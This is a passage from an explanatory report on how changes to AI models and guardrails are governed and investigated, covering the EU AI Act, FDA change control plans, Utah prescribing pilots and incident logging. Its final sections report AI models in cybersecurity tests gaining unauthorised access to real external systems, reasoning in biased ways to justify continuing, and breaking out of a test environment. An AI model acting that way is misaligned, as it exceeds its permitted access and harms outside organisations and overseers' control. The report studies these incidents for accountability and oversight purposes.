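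Rewriting a prompt or loosening a filter threshold involves no training, so $C_{\text{mod}}$ is zero however much the system's behaviour changes. The edit that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations would score zero, and so would every rule that LiSA writes. These changes affect the system around the model, so the company that makes them has duties only under the rules for AI systems, which require little of a refund assistant.

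The best argument for a compute test is that it is predictable. Before changing a model, a company can use figures its engineers already have to calculate whether the change would make it a model provider, and a regulator can repeat the calculation. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for its own trade can therefore be fairly confident that it has not become a provider. A test based on behaviour would need thousands of prompts and an agreement on which behaviours matter, and a company could choose prompts that made its change look small.

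The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". CERRE (2025) warned that such proxies may soon be poor measures of risk as fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's answers) improve. A short round of fine-tuning on harmful examples could remove a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the compute limit. The Commission could still call that change significant, since compute is only an indicator, but then companies could no longer rely on the limit.

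The test is reasonable for deciding who should document a new model, but not who should answer for a changed safety policy, because the cost of a change is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

Orrick concludes that if a modification falls below the limit, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even though the modifier has no duty to tell the provider about the change. An exception may apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name. Orrick advises model developers to use contracts that require modifiers to report changes promptly, allow audits and compensate the developer for any fines they cause. Developers of open-source models have less freedom to do this, because most restrictions on use or modification would end their exemptions under the Act.

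### Four responsibilities inside the company

Someone inside the company that holds the duties has to carry them out. For companies that sign the Code of Practice, Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Signatories must describe this division in their safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it needs the most clarification.

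- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It usually belongs to a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives who run research or products.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping those executives and watching whether their measures work. A chief risk officer could do this, but not someone who also runs research or products.
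- **Assurance** means giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate. Internal auditors normally provide it, sometimes with outside help.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on similar criteria, including whether they have a board committee for risk, an executive risk officer and an internal audit function.

The Code does not cover the refund assistant or the hiring tool, but their makers could divide the work the same way. Suppose a signatory's guardrail against help with biological weapons retrains itself every week, and an admission gate tests each new version. The Code has no procedure for a single update like this, but the four responsibilities could apply as follows.

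| Decision | Who makes it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | The head of product proposes them, and the board's risk committee accepts or rejects them | Ownership and oversight |
| Approve the update | The head of product, by signing the rules that the gate applies | Ownership |
| Stop the update | The chief risk officer's team, which can freeze retraining and restore an old version | Support and monitoring |
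| Check the result | Internal auditors, using test cases that the retraining program has never seen | Assurance |

In an invented example, the guardrail may miss at most 1% of dangerous requests and fail on at most 2% of the cases that the released version got right. One Sunday night, the program produces a version that stops a new jailbreak, misses 0.7% of dangerous requests and fails on 1.7% of those cases, so the gate lets it through. No person saw this version before it went live, but the head of product signed the rules that allowed its release and is accountable for it.

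On Monday, the risk officer's team sees that the guardrail has used up most of its allowance and freezes further retraining. The head of product objects because new attacks are spreading. They can agree to continue retraining up to 2%, but only the board's committee can raise the limit to 3%. If the guardrail later fails, an investigator can ask the committee why it accepted that figure, and the risk officer why the team did or did not step in.

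The risk officer's team needs its own technical means of blocking updates to the guardrail without asking the product team. A review process alone may not be enough, since someone got around xAI's process for Grok's prompt in May 2025.

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors need the computing power to run thousands of test prompts on each version. Without it, they can do little more than read the product team's own results.

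Under Measure 8.3, companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the Future of Life Institute lists whistleblower protection among the Code's requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though its expert testers felt that something was off about the model. A chart of responsibilities would have changed that only if someone with the power to delay the launch had taken the testers seriously.

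Latham & Watkins warns in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the Code's structures may conflict with the way companies already assign responsibility. A company whose safety team reports to the head of product, for example, might have to move that team. If the guardrail comes from an outside vendor, reorganising will not be enough. The vendor's staff run the retraining, so the developer's risk officer can stop an update only if the contract gives the developer that right.

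## How medical device regulators approve changes in advance

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice decides internally how far a guardrail may change before its board reviews it again. In the United States, medical device manufacturers can ask a regulator to approve such limits in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device, and the manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new approval for each one.

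### The problem with devices that learn

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Many others need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Whichever route the maker used, it generally must make another submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

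Retraining an AI model can easily have that effect. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month might have to file 12 submissions a year, so it has good reason not to retrain even when newer data would improve the model.

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as a remedy in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The agency's current advice for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It covers all three routes to market and recommends a plan in three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and explains what each should contain. The advice is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that plans are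 optional.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "The model will learn from experience" would not qualify, because nobody could test it. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting another make of camera, and improving results for a subgroup of the device's existing patients. The device must keep its intended use.

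The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

| Component | What the maker should explain |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect data, establish the right answers, and keep test data away from training |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance |
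| Update procedures | How updates reach devices, how users learn of them, and how the maker monitors the results |

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original device. Sangfor's deployment rule leaves out the comparison with the original. The FDA also asks what will prevent data tampering and keep developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

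The impact assessment compares the original device with versions that each include just one of the planned changes. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. Two changes that are harmless alone could cause harm together. For example, a heart monitor might still detect emergencies with either a less sensitive alarm or a noisier sensor, but miss them with both.

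### Automatic changes and local ones

A plan should state whether software will make each change automatically or a person will review it first. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on what an automatic update can do and discuss such updates with the agency early.

The maker also has to say whether a change will apply to every device or vary by hospital or patient. For a local change, it should explain which local conditions justify the difference. Local updates could make devices with the same name behave differently at two hospitals, so the FDA wants the labelling to cover site-specific changes.

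### Labels and version records

The labelling should state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After the maker carries out a change, the labelling should describe the change, summarise current performance, and explain how the maker will inform users. It should leave out planned changes that the user's version doesn't have yet, since these would mislead users. A new version or model needs a new unique device identifier if the device has to carry one.

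The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. The maker must also document each change in its quality system, the procedures that device law requires it to follow. An investigator should therefore be able to find out which version of the device a hospital was using and which plan allowed it. For many chatbots, nobody outside the company can do this.

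The FDA suggests questions for device makers to consider, including whether they will rerun old patient data through an updated model and tell patients if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. The EU rules for hiring tools have no obvious equivalent, so an applicant delayed by a faulty guardrail may never hear that the vendor has since repaired it.

### When a change falls outside the plan

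Before releasing an update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change, whether its staff followed the protocol, and whether the update met the protocol's pass marks. If so, the maker documents the update and releases it. Otherwise it must follow the ordinary rules, which usually require a new submission. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" legally, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

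A change that fails its test should not go ahead, and the maker should record the failure. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without this condition, it could keep rerunning a borderline test until the change passed by luck. The maker also cannot quietly lower the pass mark, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### One patient monitor, two updates

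The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software for intensive care. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has an authorised plan to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

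The FDA uses letters where a real plan would have figures, so suppose that the margin is 3 percentage points. The original caught 920 of 1,000 emergencies (92%), and the retrained version caught 915 of another 1,000 (91.5%). If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two sensitivities, $n$ is the number of emergencies in each test and $m$ is the margin, a standard test requires

$$(p_1 - p_0) - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{n}} > -m$$

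The left side is about −2.9 points, so the update just passes. With only 400 emergencies per version, the same two percentages would give −4.3 points and the update would fail, because a test that small could not rule out a larger loss. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without a submission.

In the other scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The discovery might save lives, but doctors who trusted the predictions could start treating patients who were never going to become unstable.

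A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol for making that change. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, as planned. But it can't use the reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) in its protocol, so it substitutes another. The FDA would require a new submission.

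### How makers have used the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Some makers may also have planned no large changes.

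Of the plans that described how the maker would notify users, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, and 30% included direct correspondence. Many makers combined methods. A doctor who already knows how to use a device is unlikely to reread its instructions and may miss a change that appears only there.

Change control plans have become more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which uses FDA data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or algorithm improvements. The public summaries described no continuous performance monitoring and gave no thresholds for when a decline would trigger retraining. The confidential files may contain these details, but hospitals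 and researchers can't check them.

Developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. Before deployment, the developers also compared the new version's results for subgroups with those of the previous version. People released this update, and the model did not learn between releases.

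It is less clear whether any authorised device learns without a human release step. The FDA's guidance allows for it, but when the first edition came out, Healthcare Dive described AI devices on the US market as "locked", meaning the algorithm could not change in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, still describes them as generally locked, and counts more than 1,500 that the FDA had cleared or authorised by June 2026. So the PCCP has a short record with planned retraining, and apparently little or none with self-updating safeguards like LiSA.

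### Canada, the UK and the EU

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for these plans. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, makers should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles give the three regulators a common vocabulary but do not by themselves exempt a change from approval in any country.

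The EU's medical device rules have no direct equivalent of the PCCP. Manufacturers instead handle changes through their quality systems and notified bodies. The EU's guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to older devices still on sale under transitional rules. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* notes that MDCG 2025-6, newer guidance on how the device rules fit with the AI Act, discusses planned changes.

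The AI Act also has an exception for changes that a provider foresaw, but it does not specify how detailed the provider's plan must be. European makers could reasonably use the three parts of the FDA's plan as a template. A notified body would not have to accept a plan that satisfied the FDA, but the plan would give it specific limits and tests to examine.

### Utah's plan for loosening human review

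A PCCP usually concerns changes to a device. Utah is trying a plan for changes to the human check on one. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. The system serves only adults, excludes severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review loosens in stages:

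- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

OpenAI also starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them later, but it has not published stages like these. In Utah, patients and officials know in advance when a safeguard will weaken and who agreed to it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot make such an agreement without the agency that regulates the profession.

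The stages depend on the number of patients, which gives only limited evidence about the error rate. If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the figure would be 0.6%. Common mistakes should appear in the first stage, but a dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 probably would not. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so some disagreement is likely even in the first 100. It would be safer to make each new stage depend on the results as well, and to return to full review if disagreement exceeds a set rate.

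An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, counts cases more carefully. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of later ones, chosen at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A good record with one class therefore does not loosen review for another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

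A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it is, Utah's stages would not replace FDA authorisation.

### A sample plan for a guardrail

No regulator requires a PCCP for a customer-support chatbot, but a company could write one anyway. The plan below is for the ride-hailing company's guardrail, which retrains itself every week. All the figures are invented.

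| Part | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain on new jailbreaks; improve accuracy in the five languages customers use most |
| Changes that need separate approval | Dropping a forbidden topic, adding a language, changing the base model, or screening messages for another assistant |
| Test data | 5,000 attacks and 6,000 legitimate messages, hidden from the retraining program; two reviewers label each one and a third settles disagreements; staff replace a fifth every month |
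| Pass marks | With 95% confidence, the new version misses at most 1 percentage point more attacks than the original and the previous version, and wrongly blocks at most 1 point more legitimate messages (2 points in any one language) |
| Failed test | Keep the old version, record the result, and find the cause before testing again |
| Release | One day in shadow mode, then 5% of customers, then everyone; no human approval if all tests pass |
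| Rollback | Restore the previous version within 15 minutes if complaints about wrongful refusals double |
| Records and notice | Log the guardrail's version with every decision; tell support staff about changes they are likely to notice |
| Combined effects | Every three months, auditors compare the current version with the original on all measures |
| Responsible people | The head of support signs the plan; the head of security can freeze updates |

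Suppose that one week's update misses 60 attacks that the original caught, and catches 50 that the original missed. It misses 10 more of the 5,000 attacks overall, or 0.2 percentage points. Because both versions saw the same messages, only the 110 on which they differ add uncertainty:

$$0.2 + 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{110}}{5{,}000} \times 100 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

That is below the 1-point limit, so the update passes this test. The company must keep the original guardrail working, because staff will need its answers to each month's new test messages.

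Limits, a test protocol and rollback carry over from medical devices to guardrails with little change. If anything, rollback is easier for a guardrail, since the company runs one copy on its own computers and doesn't have to reach machines in hundreds of hospitals. The list of changes that need separate approval may be the most useful part, because it would stop the company from treating the removal of a safety rule as another weekly update.

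### Where guardrails differ from devices

The FDA can judge a plan in advance because each device has a defined use. The patient monitor is used in intensive care, so its maker can collect test cases there. A support assistant is narrow enough for the same approach to work fairly well, but people use a general chatbot for homework, legal questions, grief and much else. No list of test cases covers all of that, and a change that helps in one area may do harm in another that nobody thought to test. The developer of a general chatbot could write separate plans for a few high-risk subjects, such as self-harm or biological weapons, and accept weaker guarantees for the rest.

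People who write jailbreaks study a guardrail and adapt to it, whereas patients' bodies do not change to get past a monitor. The hidden attacks in the test set therefore go out of date, and the guardrail can keep passing while it blocks fewer of the attacks in current use. The sample plan replaces a fifth of the messages every month for this reason. The FDA also recommends public summaries of planned changes and testing methods, but publishing these for a guardrail would give attackers some help.

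A new attack may call for a change that the plan doesn't list. A device maker would normally have to wait for the FDA, but an AI company under attack may have only hours. The company could add an emergency clause to its plan that lets staff block more messages, but never fewer, for up to three days before the full test. The system would then wrongly refuse some customers, which is tolerable when it handles refunds but could be dangerous on a crisis line, where the clause would need different terms.

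The hardest thing to transfer is the reference standard. Medicine has uncertain cases too, and the FDA asks makers how many clinicians judged each case and how they settled disagreements. But whether a patient became unstable doesn't depend on company policy, whereas whether a message advances gambling depends on a definition that can change. If the ride-hailing company's reviewers disagree about 5% of messages, a 1-point pass mark measures the reviewers' habits as much as the guardrail's performance. The company should measure that disagreement first and apply its pass marks only to cases where reviewers mostly agree. Disputed cases could go to a named person, whose decisions would become part of the policy.

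A voluntary plan also has no outside authority to enforce it. The ride-hailing company can change its pass marks as soon as an update fails, without telling anyone. It could make this harder by giving its auditors a dated copy of the plan and requiring their agreement to any change. Auditors who work for the company are a weaker check than the FDA, but they could at least tell the board if someone changed the pass marks.

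## Finding out which policy caused an incident

Under the sample plan, the ride-hailing company logs the guardrail's version with every decision. If an answer harms someone, an investigator can start from the policy that was running at the time. A safeguard that updates often may have changed several times before anyone complains, so the version running by then may be the wrong one to examine.

### The policy in force

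The guardrail is only one part of the policy. The investigator has to reconstruct everything that could have affected the answer, as it stood when the customer sent the message.

| Part | What the company needs to have kept |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, because one product name can cover several |
| System prompt | The full text the model received, including anything that code added to it |
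| Guardrail version | A copy that still runs, as well as its number |
| Threshold | The value for that call, because a request can override the saved setting |
| Memory | The stored rules and notes that the system looked up for that message |
| Tool permissions | What the assistant was allowed to do, and what each tool returned |
| Other settings | How much randomness the model used, and whether the account had special restrictions |

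With these parts, the investigator can work out whether the previous policy would have stopped the harm, and whether the policy the company tested before release would have. If the previous policy would have stopped it, the latest change contributed to the harm. If the tested policy would not have stopped it either, the weakness existed before release, and the people who approved the release have more to explain than whoever made the latest change.

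### The advice that got through on Wednesday

In an earlier example, an employee of the ride-hailing company loosened the guardrail's threshold on Monday, and on Wednesday the assistant gave a customer dangerous advice about a medicine. The guardrail gives each draft answer a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks the answer if the score reaches the threshold. Suppose the guardrail also retrains itself every night. The figures are invented.

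| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 16:20 | The employee raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, so the guardrail blocks less |
| Wednesday 02:00 | Version 42 of the guardrail replaces version 41 |
| Wednesday 09:14 | The assistant recommends a dangerous dose of travel-sickness medicine |
| Thursday 02:00 | Version 43 replaces version 42 |
| Thursday 11:30 | The customer's complaint arrives |

On Thursday, a support worker pastes the advice into the guardrail, which blocks it. The worker might conclude that the customer misremembered. But the company has kept the conversation and the old policy versions, so an engineer can run the same advice through each version at both thresholds.

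| Guardrail | Harm score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, tested before release | 0.72 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Version 41 | 0.66 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Version 42 | 0.55 | Blocks | **Lets through** |
| Version 43 | 0.74 | Blocks | Blocks |

Only the combination in force on Wednesday morning lets the advice through. The employee can truthfully say that the guardrail would have blocked it without the update, and so can the head of support, who signed the rules for retraining, about the old threshold. The two changes caused the incident together, so both people have something to explain.

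Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose version 41 had scored the advice 0.58 and version 42 had scored it 0.45. Undoing only the update would not have stopped the advice, because 0.58 is below the new threshold. Undoing only Monday's edit would not have stopped it either, because 0.45 is below both thresholds. Undoing both would have stopped it. The investigator therefore has to test combinations of changes. Restoring the policy tested before release is a good first test because it undoes every later change at once.

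If a guardrail lost a protection weeks earlier, the company can search its past versions for the update responsible. Suppose version 1 blocks an answer and version 41 doesn't. An engineer can test the version in the middle, narrow the search to the half where the verdict changed, and repeat. This takes at most six tests to find an update that changed the verdict. Other updates may have changed it too, since a guardrail can lose a protection, regain it and lose it again.

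A guardrail built on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same text, so a single replay is weak evidence. If version 41 blocked the advice in 46 of 50 replays, that version would probably have blocked it on Wednesday.

### What the company can prove without the old versions

| What the company kept | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Only the current version | Version 43 blocks the advice |
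| Times, version numbers and settings | Version 42 was running at 0.60, but not what another version would have done |
| Old versions and settings, but not the conversation | Version 42 was weaker on medical questions in general |
| All of these and the conversation | Undoing either change would have stopped this advice |

The company can easily keep old versions of a small guardrail. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.7 billion weights takes up 3.4 gigabytes, so a year of nightly versions would fit on a single 2-terabyte hard drive. Conversations are harder to keep because they contain personal data, and the company may have to delete them before a complaint arrives. It could keep conversations about high-risk subjects for longer, under tighter access, if privacy law allows.

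An edit to the system prompt is harder to investigate than a change to the guardrail. An engineer can test an old guardrail by running it on a stored answer, but to test an old prompt, they have to generate a new answer with the main model. That requires the old model as well as the old prompt.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator also has to trust the list of changes. If the company's own staff keep it, someone could later delete Monday's edit or move it to after the incident. A hash-chained log makes this visible. A hash function, $H$, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

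$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The two bars mean that the program joins the new record to the previous fingerprint before applying $H$. If someone edits Monday's record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

Someone who controls the whole log could edit an entry and then recalculate all the fingerprints. The company can make this detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. A rewritten log would then not match the auditor's copy.

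The chain can't reveal a change that nobody recorded, or a false reason entered at the time. The gate that Akhtyamov simulated reduces the risk of unrecorded changes because it writes each record before the change takes effect. Each record contains fingerprints of the old and new instructions. A fingerprint can confirm that a file is version 42, but nobody can rebuild version 42 from it, so the company still has to keep the file.

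Even with a complete log and every file attached, the company may not be able to reproduce what its assistant did. Akhtyamov distinguishes auditing a change from reproducing behaviour. The developer of a hosted model may have changed it, its randomness settings may have drifted, a tool may return different data, or the assistant may look up different documents. Suppose the ride-hailing company restores Tuesday's system prompt and the assistant now gives safe advice about the medicine. The old prompt may be safer, or the developer may have updated the model since Wednesday. The company can find out which only if the developer still offers the earlier version of the model, so it should ask for that in the contract.

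### What the EU requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and check how it operates. The article specifies what to record only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

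The article doesn't expressly require a log to include the version of a safeguard, but there is a good argument that it does so indirectly. A log can hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification to a self-updating guardrail if it doesn't show when the guardrail changed. A vendor could reply that its technical documentation describes changes and that the log needs to cover only events in use. But an investigator with both the log and the documentation would still have to match them by time, which fails when customers receive an update at different times or when a request can override a setting. Recording the version with each decision avoids this problem and adds almost no burden.

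Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, the company's guide to its own compliance, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26(6).

Six months may be too short for a hiring tool. A rejected applicant might learn only a year later that the tool treated other applicants in the same way. The vendor could still argue about whether six months was an appropriate period, but the logs would be gone. These articles on logs also don't require the vendor to keep old guardrails in working order, so a vendor could have a perfect record that version 42 was running but no way to find out what it would do.

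### Serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

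| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. For medical devices and some systems already subject to similar reporting rules, the AI Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. A provider that built a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model usually reports to the AI Office instead, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke (2026).

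These deadlines don't bind anyone yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives incident reporting the same start dates as the other high-risk rules, the first being December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Some online versions of the Act still show August 2026 for Article 73, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until the later dates.

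The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

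The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. The effect can be indirect. If a hiring tool discards qualified applicants because of their gender and the employer considers only those who remain, the tool is a cause even though a person made the final choice. The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use. This exclusion probably does not apply when an employer lowers a guardrail's sensitivity in the vendor's own menu, because the vendor should have expected that use.

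The draft would require reports only for significant, large-scale breaches of fundamental rights. A report would probably be needed if a guardrail caused an employer to exclude hundreds of women, but might not be if it briefly delayed a few applicants with career breaks.

A provider must report an incident if its AI system caused the harm, even if it does not know which version was responsible. A provider that no longer has a copy of its old guardrails therefore still has to report. Article 73 also requires it to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, which will be harder without that copy.

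### Changing the system before an inquiry

A company that learns of a dangerous fault will want to fix it immediately, but the fix may destroy evidence of the cause. After reporting an incident, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Read literally, this rule covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so it does not cover a nightly update.

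Under the draft guidance's broader interpretation of the duty, any change that could harm the authorities' assessment would require notice. Examples include software updates and new settings for a component involved in the incident, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring and modifying log files. A hiring vendor would therefore have to notify the authorities before its guardrail's next automatic update if the guardrail played a part in the incident. Otherwise, a guardrail that updates every night could change 15 times before the 15-day reporting deadline.

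Article 73 requires notice but does not say that the provider must wait for permission, so the vendor can protect applicants quickly. The safest order is to copy the faulty guardrail and its memory, inform the authorities, and then restore an older version. Because the copy preserves the evidence, leaving the fault in place would put more people at risk for no benefit.

However, the duty begins too late for the medicine example. Version 43 replaced version 42 more than nine hours before the complaint arrived, when nobody at the company knew there was anything to preserve. The AI Office's power, in Osborne Clarke's text, to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents also comes too late. Only a company that routinely stores each version will still have the one that was in use during the incident.

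An authority that can't complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days the information it considers relevant. This procedure would help the authority learn whether the developer had updated the model, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the old version running.

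### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by a partner company. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so the policy in force was not the one that customers use.

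Finding the incidents took several searches. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts the scan had missed in which the models had internet access, along with a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed some of the material, so METR's independent inquiry is a useful check. METR has access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

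Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the models' conduct partly to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

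To separate the causes, Anthropic used the same method as the engineer in the medicine example. It replayed parts of three of the incidents under different conditions, tried its safeguards on them, and built similar tests for newer models.

| What Anthropic changed or considered | Result |
|---|---|
| No internet access | Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 switched on | Would have blocked all three |
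| Classifiers from Claude Code's automatic mode switched on | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Stronger hints to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real | Little change until the evidence was unmistakable |
| Clues to Claude Opus 4.7 that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead much less often |
| Newer models in a similar simulated test | Acted harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 |

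These results show that both the set-up and the models were at fault. If the test had been properly isolated, the models could not have reached anyone. With the usual safeguards on, the same mistake would probably have done no damage in the three main cases. None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack, and people could have corrected that too. But a correctly behaving model would still have stopped when it saw that the systems were real.

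One of the models, an internal research version, stopped after concluding that its surroundings were real, but it continued on most replays from the same point. An investigator who looked only at the original run would have given that model too much credit.

A separate incident supports the view that the models' conduct mattered. The UK's AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain the incident. The safeguards were also off during this test.

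Responsibility is shared, though not necessarily equally. The partner built the faulty environment. Anthropic trained the models, chose to run them without safeguards, and relied on the environment's isolation. It has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. A fair judgement also depends on what each company had agreed to check, and TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding between them.

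### The Commission's questions

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext.

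The Commission then sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

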